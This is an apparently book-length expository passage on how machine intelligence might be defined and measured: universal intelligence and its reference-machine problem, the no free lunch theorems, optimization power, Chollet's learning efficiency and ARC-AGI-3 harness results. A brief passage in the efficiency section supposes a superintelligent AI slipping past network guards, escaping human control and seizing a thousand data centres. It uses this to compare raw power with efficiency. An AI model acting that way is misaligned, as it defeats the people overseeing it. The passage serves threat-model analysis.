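Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An IQ test might include the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, where the expected next number is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. Both answers fit the evidence, so people who answer 10 are relying on simplicity. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has the same problem, and the weights mean that agents who prefer simple explanations do better on average.

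More intelligent agents do not do better every time. Legg and Hutter imagine someone who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks of each in turn, "Yes or no?" The player gets the note after a "yes" and loses it after a "no". An intelligent player soon learns to say "yes", but when the player says it for the thirteenth note, the questioner shoots the player, having planned this from the start. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said "no" and lived. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice on the evidence.

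An environment can be complex without being difficult. An enormously complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is very easy, but it still gets a small weight because the weight depends only on the length of the program.

### Which agents score high

Legg and Hutter check that the formula ranks several agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it doesn't exploit even simple patterns. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low because it excels in one fairly complex environment but fails in almost all others, including trivially simple ones.

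A basic learning program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue. But it would miss the pattern in an environment that rewards the agent only for switching between "up" and "down", because it doesn't connect its current action with its last one. A program that remembers two steps would find this pattern. One that also plans two steps ahead does better still, because it will take a small loss now for a larger gain in the next round.

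AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Legg and Hutter do not know where people would rank on this scale. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they accept that some learning algorithms might compare well with people. A human-referenced definition makes the comparison with people part of what "superintelligent" means, whereas under this one someone would have to measure whether any machine is more intelligent than a person, and by how much.

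### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares give a popular version of the same idea in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they describe intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. Prediction means working out what one will observe, and steering means choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. To score well on Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent needs both, since it has to work out what kind of environment it is in and then act to collect the reward.

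*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement to the book, explains that two very good predictors will tend to agree because there is only one reality to check their predictions against, while two very good steerers may aim for different outcomes. For example, two expert navigators would predict the same tides but might sail to different ports.

This version is much easier to understand than the formula, but it doesn't specify how wide a range of situations a system must handle or how to weigh success in one against failure in another, so it may cover things that few people would call intelligent. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* points out that markets both predict and steer. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that a market is intelligent to some degree, but they would then need a scale to measure how intelligent it is.

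Chen finds that definitions based on prediction explain a lot and are practical to test, but don't explain how predictions lead to behaviour or benefit. He adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions, which is close to steering.

### How the reference machine can change the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in sort command can describe a sorting task in a few symbols, while another might need a page. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a *reference machine*, in effect the programming language in which they measure program length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a machine resembling the language Lisp would give more weight to environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would give more to environments built from logical rules.

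An invented example with three environments shows the effect. Agent A is very good in the first environment and poor in the other two. Agent B is mediocre in the first and very good in the others.

| | A's reward | B's reward | K and weight, machine 1 | K and weight, machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 (0.5) | 1 (0.5) |
| Environment 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 (0.25) | 3 (0.125) |
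| Environment 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 (0.125) | 4 (0.0625) |

On machine 1, A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.525. The same sum for B gives 0.5375, so B is slightly more intelligent. On machine 2, the second and third environments each take one more bit to describe. A now scores about 0.488 and B about 0.369, so A is clearly more intelligent, even though both agents earn the same rewards in each environment as before.

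Legg and Hutter concede that changing the universal machine can change how agents rank. The usual defence is that the difference between machines is bounded. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translating program, so switching machines lengthens the shortest program for anything by at most the length of the translator. That length doesn't depend on what is being described. For a string with a complexity of a billion bits, a translator of a few hundred bits makes no practical difference.

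It can change the weights greatly, because they depend exponentially on K. If no K changes by more than *c* bits, no weight changes by more than a factor of 2^*c*, and neither does any agent's score. An agent is therefore certain to keep its lead only if its score was more than 2^(2*c*) times its rival's. With *c* = 1, as in the example, its score must have been more than four times its rival's, but B's lead was only about 2 per cent. With *c* = 100, the required ratio is a number with 61 digits.

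No agent could have such a lead over a reasonable rival. Leike and Hutter (2015) mention in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that one can choose the machine so that an agent acting at random scores one half. No score can exceed 1, so even a perfect agent would be less than twice as intelligent as the random one. The bound alone can't guarantee that a brilliant agent stays ahead of a random one.

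The bound is much more useful for pure prediction. Suppose a predictor uses the same weighting to guess the next digit of a sequence that follows some computable rule. The complexity of the sequence limits the total number of mistakes, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number. Two hundred extra mistakes would matter a lot over 300 predictions but hardly at all over a million. The predictor sees the right answer after every guess, so it corrects its initial assumptions as it goes.

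An agent that has to act is worse off, because it sees only the results of its own actions. Someone who decides at first sight that a restaurant is dangerous and never goes in will never find out that the food is good. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, the bound applies to prediction but not to steering.

### Leike and Hutter's result

Leike and Hutter proved how badly this can turn out. They start with any policy that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing". They construct an environment that behaves just as the agent would otherwise expect as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever after the agent does anything else. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment's program is so short that the environment outweighs all the others combined by, for example, a thousand to one.

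AIXI does nothing if it uses this machine, because nearly all the weight is on an environment that would punish it for acting. It also never discovers its mistake, since an agent that does nothing sees the same things whether or not the threat is real. It would act only if it expected almost no reward from doing nothing. A prior is the set of weights an agent starts with, and Leike and Hutter call this one a *dogmatic prior*.

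The same construction could trap AIXI in other ways. With a row of slot machines, it could keep playing any machine that pays something, even if another pays far more. In a guessing game, it could follow a policy that gets only a third of the answers right, even though tossing a coin would get half.

An AIXI that uses a badly chosen reference machine can have a universal intelligence score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible when measured on the original machine. And any policy a computer could follow, even doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible on some reference machine.

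A simpler way to rig the measure is to put 99.9 per cent of the weight on an environment where one choice of first action leads to full reward forever and any other leads to none. An agent that happens to choose the right action scores above 0.999, and the rest score below 0.001, whatever else they can do. If AIXI's first action is not the right one, AIXI comes out as nearly the least intelligent agent possible.

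Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective", in the sense that it depends on the choice of machine. This is surprising because Hutter helped devise the measure, and his earlier paper with Legg described it as free of subjective criteria. The proof shows that the formula allows absurd rankings, but it uses machines chosen to produce them and doesn't show that two ordinary programming languages would do so.

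A natural response is to allow only sensible machines. Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) had already shown that the measure needs some constraint on the machine to be unbiased, but such a constraint is hard to state. Leike and Hutter consider requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard one, but someone would then have to choose the standard machine. This requirement also may not exclude the bad cases. For the thousand-to-one machine, the translator in one direction needs only about ten bits. In the other direction it has to describe the favoured policy, among other things, and "do nothing" takes few bits to describe.

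Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard by looking for a natural set of weights over machines, based on how easily each can imitate the others, but he proved that no such set exists.

Legg and Veness had suggested a different solution in 2011, which was to let agents practise on sample environments before the test. They expected that very powerful agents would then score well on any reference machine. Leike and Hutter's agents get no practice. Practice would help an agent that explores, since it could learn which kinds of environment the machine weights most heavily, but it might not help an agent whose starting assumptions prevent it from exploring.

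### The no free lunch theorems

The *no free lunch theorems* show why treating all problems equally fails, even though it may seem fairer if every choice of weights favours some agents.

Suppose a forager meets four kinds of mushroom: large red, small red, large brown and small brown. Each kind is either safe or poisonous, so there are sixteen possible combinations. The forager learns that the first three kinds are safe and has to guess about the small brown ones. Only two of the sixteen combinations fit what the forager has learned, one in which the small brown mushrooms are safe and one in which they are poisonous. If all sixteen were equally likely to begin with, these two are still equally likely, and either guess has a 50 per cent chance of being right.

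The same is true whatever the forager learns about the first three kinds. There are eight possible sets of findings, and each leaves two possible worlds that disagree about the fourth kind. Averaged over all sixteen worlds, every method of learning gets the fourth kind right exactly half the time. Memory helps only with the three kinds already seen, so a forager who expects the opposite of every pattern predicts the fourth as well as a careful scientist does.

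The theorems extend this to problems of any size. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all methods of searching for the best solution perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Hibbard proved a similar result for a version of Legg and Hutter's measure that uses only finite machines.

Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, have argued that universal intelligence is therefore impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems assume equal weights, which their formula does not use. This answers the objection as stated. Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, also cite the theorems when they call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible. Their more relevant point is that a system with finite resources cannot be good at everything.

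The theorems do limit what an ability to solve "arbitrary problems" can mean. The problems have to come from some range in which certain problems count for more. If all possible problems counted equally, no way of learning would be better than any other, and nothing could be more intelligent than a person.

### Does the structure of the world justify the weights?

Defenders of universal intelligence reply that equal weighting is not neutral. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that it implies that what a learner has seen is no evidence about what it hasn't seen. Giving the sixteen mushroom worlds equal weight means assuming that colour and size are no guide to poison, and the theorem's conclusion that nobody can learn from them follows from that assumption. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the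 equal-weight assumption "misguided" for real situations, because it makes random data as likely as data with a pattern.

Patterns are very rare among all possible strings of data. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few short programs to produce them. Weighting all problems equally therefore gives most of the weight to noise, whereas the problems people face have patterns. Food that was safe yesterday is usually safe today, and objects keep falling in the same direction. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real learning problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, have built-in biases that suit it.

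If this is right, one general method can work across many fields. Lattimore and Hutter argue that a single preference for simple patterns is enough for a program to succeed in all the interesting fields. They reject the common argument, based on the no free lunch theorems, that every field needs specially designed methods.

This reply defeats the claim that general problem-solving is impossible. A machine can do chemistry without being good at predicting coin tosses, just as a chemist can. The reply is less successful as a defence of Legg and Hutter's particular weights.

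One gap is that "structured" does not specify a reference machine. All the machines in the earlier examples favour some kind of structure, even Leike and Hutter's dogmatic machine, because the environment that punishes action is simple by that machine's standard. Someone who accepts that the world is structured still can't say whether agent A or B is more intelligent in the three-environment example.

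Legg and Hutter also need a reason for giving simple environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to connect intelligence with decisions in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Defending the razor by the past success of simple theories is circular, because expecting that success to continue means preferring the simple hypothesis that the future resembles the past. The *Treatise* accepts that one has to assume some bias towards structure. The circularity is less damaging than it looks, because everyone who learns from experience relies on a similar assumption. But that assumption supports only a general preference for simplicity, not the exact rule that each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

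Under that rule, an environment whose shortest program is 100 bits longer than another's counts about 10³⁰ times less. Designing a computer chip or negotiating a treaty would take a long program to describe, so success at either would add almost nothing to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter can fairly say that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. But two agents with nearly the same score, even a very high one, could differ enormously in engineering or diplomacy.

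One could instead weight environments by how often they occur in the physical world. Legg and Veness describe a reference machine that closely resembles reality, so that a given challenge would be as likely to appear in the test as in life. A less ambitious version might include only three-dimensional space and elementary physics. This would give chip design a weight closer to its real importance and exclude environments that arbitrarily penalize every action.

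But such a machine would be much harder to build than a simple one, and physics alone does not determine which problems to include. A whale, a bacterium and a bond trader live under the same physical laws but face almost entirely different problems, so whoever builds the test would have to decide whose problems to sample. Weighting by simplicity avoids that decision but requires an arbitrary choice of language.

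### Measuring it in practice

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, even after fixing the reference machine. The sum covers infinitely many environments, and K is *incomputable*, meaning that no program can work it out for every case. Proving that a program is the shortest one that does a job requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those may run forever, and no general method can tell which. Finding a short program therefore shows only that K is no larger than that program's length.

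Legg and Hutter do not consider this a fault in the definition. They compare their definition with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no pattern. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so statisticians check for many common ones. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could design a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter would rather keep the exact definition and look for better tests.

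Legg and Veness built such a test, which they call the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generated programs at random, symbol by symbol, and used each one as an environment. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so simpler environments get more weight without anyone having to calculate K. They used a programming language called BF, which has eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces random values. They discarded any program that ran for too long. The agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sample, on a scale from −100 to 100. They reversed the rewards in half the runs so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

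Legg and Veness tested a random agent, four fairly simple learning programs and MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI and can run on a real computer. They ran most of them in 10,000 sampled environments. When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order that Legg and Veness expected, with the random agent last and MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials all the scores fell. The simpler programs kept their order, but MC-AIXI dropped from first place because it learns slowly. The ranking therefore depended on trial length as well as on the weights. Giving MC-AIXI more computing effort for planning consistently raised its score.

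The results changed little when Legg and Veness varied two details of the language: the number of symbols the environments could use and the order in which the agent received its observation and reward. This is some evidence that the measure behaves better with ordinary machines than Leike and Hutter's worst cases suggest, but it is limited because all the variants were close relatives of BF. Legg and Veness say that a single reference machine gives them only one data point, though they were encouraged that the first one they tried worked. They also judged the ranking by whether it matched their own expectations about which programs were more intelligent, and the test could not show that those expectations were right.

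The sampled environments had little in common with everyday life. Programs of fewer than five symbols produced nothing very interesting, and by 30 symbols Legg and Veness found many of the environments incomprehensible.

Legg and Veness did not test people, but Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did, using a related but simpler test in which rewards and punishments moved along a fixed random path through a few states. The people did no better than a basic learning algorithm that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. Legg and Veness suspect that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. That is probably part of the explanation, and it means that a machine could beat people on this kind of test without being better at the problems people usually face.

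## Quickly and efficiently: intelligence as results per resource

Legg and Hutter's measure counts the reward an agent collects but ignores the resources it uses to collect it. An example in *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, by former MIRI director Luke Muehlhauser, makes this look like a mistake. If Bill Gates gave someone ten billion dollars, the recipient could achieve many more goals in many more environments, for instance by hiring engineers and lawyers, but few people would say the gift had made them more intelligent. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* compares two agents that are equally good at getting what they want, and the one that needs far fewer resources seems more intelligent. Dividing what an agent achieves by the resources it uses would account for both cases.

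A commenter on an internet forum raised a different problem with the example of a magic wand that turns any solid object it touches into gold, in any environment and despite any obstacle. If intelligence is the power to bring about a chosen result whatever the circumstances, the wand is highly intelligent, which is plainly wrong. Counting resources doesn't solve the problem, because the wand uses none. The wand lacks breadth, since it can only make gold. It would score badly on Legg and Hutter's formula, where the environment determines what earns a reward, and does well only on a definition that measures a system against its own goal.

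The commenter also argued that an AI that wanted only paperclips would be as unintelligent as the wand, since it too has a single goal. Someone replied that such an AI would have to solve many different problems to get its paperclips, such as designing machines and talking to people. That reply seems right, because breadth depends on how many kinds of problem a system can solve on the way to its goal. A system with one final goal can therefore be as broad as one with many.

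### Optimization power in bits

Measuring intelligence as results per resource requires a measure of results, and Yudkowsky proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He starts by observing that someone who knows what a powerful agent wants can often predict the outcome without being able to predict the steps. For example, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport in a foreign city can predict the destination but not the turns.

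*Optimization power* is a measure of how small a target the agent hits. To calculate it, one lists the possible outcomes and ranks them by the agent's own preferences. One then finds the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent brought about:

optimization power = log₂(1 ÷ share of outcomes at least as good)

Yudkowsky measures optimisation in bits. An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 is worth 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is a quarter and the agent has exerted 2 bits. The worst outcome is worth 0 bits, and each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because these shares can be extremely small. For example, someone shuffling the letters of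 a book would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky explains why agents' intelligence can't be compared by how much each agent values what it gets. Decision theorists represent preferences by numbers called utilities, which have no fixed unit. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by five describes the same preferences, so a utility of 50 for one agent can't be compared with 80 for another. The rarity of an outcome doesn't change with the unit, so it can be used to compare agents that want different things, and calculating it doesn't require any reference to humans.

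### What the number depends on

The same event can count as many bits of optimization or none, depending on what the agent wanted. Any particular sequence of thirty coin tosses is one of about a billion, so an observer can always claim afterward that some mind wanted exactly that sequence and used 30 bits of optimization to get it. Yudkowsky answers that a preference should be attributed only if it shortens the description of what happens. Stating that someone wanted a particular random sequence takes about as long as stating the sequence, so it explains nothing. "This program wants to win at chess" is short and helps predict the end of every game the program plays.

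The number also depends on which outcomes are on the list and how likely each would have been without the agent. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If a person who made no effort would get something at least as good as a taco one time in four in Berkeley and one time in 1,024 in the desert, the taco is worth 2 bits in Berkeley and 10 in the desert. This result is sensible, but someone had to supply the default probabilities. The commenter thinks working them out is most of the problem, because they already contain the judgement about which tasks are hard.

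Ranking the outcomes also discards how much better one is than another. The second-best of three outcomes scores about 0.6 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by measuring every outcome against the worst one possible. But then adding a bad enough outcome to the list, even one with no chance of happening, can make an agent's measured power arbitrarily low. The article leaves this problem unsolved.

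Even with the preferences and outcomes settled, a rare outcome may be easy to reach. A commenter named Toby illustrated this to Yudkowsky with two tasks, each requiring a string of ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the string must be a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Vastly more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, although writing a song is much harder than printing ten million zeros.

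Yudkowsky replied that the first task, printing zeros, looks easy only because people see the short program that solves it. It would be the harder of the two for something that tried strings at random and learned only whether each was right. He is right, and this shows that optimization power measures how hard a task is for a blind searcher, which is seldom what anyone cares about. Dividing optimization power by resources makes the example more awkward, because a program that prints zeros uses almost none and would count as extraordinarily intelligent if the definition didn't also require breadth.

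### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence is *efficient cross-domain optimization*, which means hitting small targets in many fields while using few resources. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) uses two examples to show why each part is needed. Deep Blue had the optimization power to steer a chess game towards a win against Kasparov, but it could do nothing else. Natural selection has both power and breadth, since it has produced organisms suited to very different surroundings, but it is extremely slow. Yudkowsky estimates that it has had 3.85 billion years and about 10⁴⁴ experiments, and he thinks human engineers with the same time and number of experiments would produce far better designs.

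The economist Robin Hanson doubted this measure would work. He first asked what distinguished optimization power from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely goals. When Yudkowsky answered by taking resources into account, Hanson objected that simply dividing by them made little sense. He recommended a production function, which economists use to describe how output on a task changes with each input.

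Yudkowsky conceded much of this in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion calculations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratio is the same, but he suspected that the second mind was better designed. He admitted that dividing by resources was "handwaving", a way of telling people to pay attention to resources.

The ratio can be very misleading. Suppose a program generates outcomes at random and keeps the best one. It needs about two tries to reach the best half of outcomes, which is 1 bit, and about 1,024 tries to reach the best 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits. It therefore gets 0.5 bits per try if it stops after two tries and about 0.01 if it continues to 1,024. By this measure, the same program is about fifty times more intelligent if it stops early.

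The comparison also depends on which resources are counted. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so an engineer's brain uses about 0.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in ten hours of thinking about a problem. Suppose a machine finds the same solution in six minutes and uses 5 kWh. The machine is 100 times more efficient with time but 25 times less efficient with energy. Economists usually combine different inputs by their market prices. Yudkowsky objects that this leaves the valuation to the market, so the measure couldn't be used to assess how intelligent a market is. He adds that information is hard to count in units, because two copies of a file are worth about as much as one.

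If hardware counts as a resource, an AI system that took over a thousand data centres and ran on all of them would become much more capable but no more intelligent, just like the person with the ten billion dollars.

Yudkowsky fell back on a comparison that doesn't need a single number, in which one system is more intelligent than another if it achieves more with the same resources. This gives only a partial ordering, so many pairs of systems can't be ranked. MIRI keeps the ratio as an imprecise working definition and suggests making it more exact by averaging over a standard set of goals and environments, with a penalty for resource use. The average could reflect human interests without depending on human performance, for example by giving more weight to doing science than to painting abstract art, and to succeeding in the solar system than inside a black hole.

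### When efficiency and danger part

Two hypothetical systems have the same preferences and work on the same task. System A exerts 10 bits of optimization and uses 2 kWh. System B exerts 20 bits and uses 100 kWh.

| | Bits | Energy | Bits per kWh | Outcome reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 2 kWh | 5 | best 1 in 1,024 |
| System B | 20 | 100 kWh | 0.2 | best 1 in 1,048,576 |

By the ratio, A is 25 times more intelligent than B, even though B reaches an outcome about a thousand times rarer. The partial ordering doesn't rank them, because A uses fewer resources and B achieves more.

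A could use B's energy for fifty runs and keep the best result. If each run lands at random somewhere in the best 1 in 1,024, the best of fifty will typically be worth about 16 bits. Matching B's 20 bits would take roughly a thousand runs and 2,000 kWh, twenty times what B uses, even though B gets far fewer bits per kWh. Repetition also works only if the failures can be discarded. A chemist can throw away a thousand bad molecules, but a system trying to break into a network unnoticed may get only one attempt.

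Suppose that getting past the people guarding the network takes 15 bits of optimization. B can do this in one attempt, but A can't. B's inefficiency helps the guards only if they can cut off its electricity. The claim that a superintelligent AI would escape human control is therefore about what it could do with the resources it has or could get, which is closer to optimization power than to efficiency. Yudkowsky draws the same distinction, and recommends using efficiency to measure intelligence and optimization power to discuss raw impact.

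Efficiency matters more for forecasts because it affects how many copies of a system a company can afford to run and how much the system might do with a larger budget. An efficient system that is harmless on a laptop could be dangerous in a data centre.

Bits also don't measure danger. A system that arranged sand grains in one exact pattern could exert an enormous number of bits without hurting anyone. In Yudkowsky's example, Kasparov could have beaten Deep Blue by kicking it off the table, which takes little optimization compared with finding good chess moves. Deep Blue had no defence because it could only deal with chess. Yudkowsky grants that he devised his definition for other work and that it may not suit the study of an intelligence explosion, because the size of the target corresponds poorly to anything in the historical record.

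### Efficiency in learning

The AI researcher François Chollet chose a different result and a different resource. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, as the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarises it, treats intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, rather than as skill at particular tasks. His reason resembles Muehlhauser's. Money can buy results without intelligence, and developers can produce skill without it by giving a system enough training data or writing the answers into it.

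Chollet's measure has three main terms. *Priors* are what the system already knows about a task before it starts learning, whether from evolution or from its designers. *Experience* is the relevant information it takes in while learning. *Generalization difficulty* is how much of the task the training leaves for the system to work out for itself. For a system that reaches a required level of skill at one task, the core of the formula is:

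generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet expresses all three as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task, so they can be added and divided. He then averages over possible courses of training and a chosen range of tasks.

Suppose two systems reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game whose generalization difficulty is 0.6. Both have priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.2 and scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. The other needs experience of 0.5 and scores 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1, so the first is twice as efficient at learning. A lookup table of the kind Block imagined would score low because its priors would contain the whole solution. Like universal intelligence, Chollet's measure is incomputable.

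The range of tasks has to be limited, because the no free lunch theorems rule out a learner that does well on all possible problems. Chollet limits it to the kinds of tasks humans can handle. He argues that evolution has specialised people too, and that human intelligence is the only general intelligence available as a standard. A comparison with people is also fair only if both sides start with similar knowledge. His formula doesn't refer to humans, but this choice of tasks makes the measure depend on human abilities in practice. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

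### How ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency

The Foundation's latest test, ARC-AGI-3, applies this idea using small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes are no advantage.

The designers try to keep priors and experience equal for people and machines instead of measuring them. The games rely only on basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can collide, that shapes can be symmetrical and that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters or numbers and avoid cultural conventions such as green meaning "go". Most of the games are private so that developers can't train on them. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the human testers saw each game once, had a single attempt and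 were given the same information as the AI systems.

The score compares the number of actions an AI system takes with the number a person takes. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the designers ranked the people who finished it by how few actions they used and took someone near the middle, such as the third of five, as the human baseline. The basic score for a level is:

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

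The score squares the ratio of the baseline number of actions to the number the system takes, which increases the penalty for wasted actions. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores zero, later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than people.

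*ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that data, time, computing power and risk are all resources, but makes the "opinionated decision" to use actions in place of all of them. A player who quickly works out the rules uses fewer actions than one who tries things blindly. But reasoning steps and calls to software tools inside the model do not count as actions, so a system could calculate for a year before each move and still get full marks.

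The designers report that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. This means that at least two people completed each game, not that a typical person completes them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scores 48 per cent.

### One model, two scores

When the Foundation released the test in March 2026, no leading AI model scored above 1 per cent. By July, according to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game and determines what the model can remember from one move to the next.

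With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories so that they still fit. ARC Prize ran the model with different amounts of reasoning before each move. Three of the settings gave these scores and costs:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
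|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort nearly halved the cost of the whole test, because the model thought harder about each move and needed fewer moves. In this case, then, counting actions did not conceal a high reasoning cost. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, on games solved with both harnesses, runs with the better one, the adapter, used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and were about 3.66 times faster.

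The right score to use depends on the comparison. Measuring progress between models requires the same harness. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still a large improvement.

The adapter arguably makes comparisons with people fairer, because a human player remembers why they made the last move, and a harness that discards a model's reasoning deprives it of that memory. However, a harness suited to one company's models may inflate their scores. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that rival developers can't use the adapter. Chollet told The Decoder in July that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept this if testers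 clearly reported the settings and the cost.

Either way, the test measures the efficiency of a model together with its software. Burnell and colleagues accept that this is also true of their tests, but here changing only the memory raises the result from well below the human baseline to roughly level with it. According to Research & Development World, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels it completed in a maximum-effort run with the adapter, and averaged 51.7 per cent fewer moves per level.

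This is strong evidence that a machine can learn unfamiliar games of this kind in fewer moves than people do, but weaker evidence of efficiency in Chollet's full sense. Before its first move, Astra had absorbed far more text and practice than any person could in a lifetime, and the score doesn't account for how much of that was relevant. The Foundation had already found signs that an earlier model, Google's Gemini 3, had learned the format of ARC-AGI-1 or 2 from its training data. Private games make memorising the answers less likely, but they don't remove the benefit of having practised on similar ones. ARC Prize also says that a near-perfect score doesn't prove AGI, because the games are bounded and fully predictable, unlike most real problems.

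### Limits that bind every solver

No system can solve arbitrary problems quickly if "arbitrary" includes every problem one can state. Some problems are *undecidable*, meaning that no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. The best-known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for all programs, however fast it runs or however much memory it has.

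Other problems have a procedure that always works but seems to take far too long. Suppose someone has to make 60 yes-or-no choices that interact, and the only method is to check every combination. There are about 10¹⁸ combinations, so a machine that checked a billion a second would need about 36 years. One more choice would double the time. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more choices in the same time. Time that multiplies like this as the problem grows is called *exponential*. Most computer scientists believe that many practical problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, need roughly exponential time in the worst case, but nobody has proved it.

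These results constrain machines of any design, including a speed superintelligence, which gains only a fixed factor over a slower mind. As far as anyone knows, they constrain people too, so they don't rule out machines exceeding humans. A chess player can beat another player without solving chess, and a delivery firm can beat its competitors without finding the shortest possible route. Good methods often find routes within a few per cent of the best, even when proving which route is best is impractical.

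Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the Busy Beaver, an undecidable problem that asks how long the longest-running program of a given size can run before it stops. A system can predict the answers only up to a size limited by its own complexity. Yudkowsky argues that even a civilisation spread across a galaxy probably couldn't predict many of them, so this limit is hardly a handicap.

Exponentially growing resource needs are a more serious objection to rapid self-improvement than to superhuman ability. Yudkowsky describes but doesn't share the view that an AI would need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. Each round of improvement would then yield less than the one before, and an intelligence explosion would fizzle out. He answers that human evolution did not need ten times as long for each comparable gain in ability.

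Chess gives some support to both views. Programs need exponentially more computing power to look steadily further ahead, which steadily raises their Elo rating, the measure used to rank chess players. But a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead means about a hundred to one, so a modest gain in points can leave the weaker player with almost no chance. Programs could also raise their ratings through better methods, which had improved much faster than hardware in the years before Yudkowsky wrote.

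How far a machine could exceed people at a task depends on how far people fall short of the best possible performance. A careful child already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. Chess programs play far better than the world champion, even though none has solved the game. Nobody knows how much better than people a machine could be at designing chips or persuading voters, and the theory of computation doesn't give the limit.

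## Whether intelligence is one quantity or many abilities

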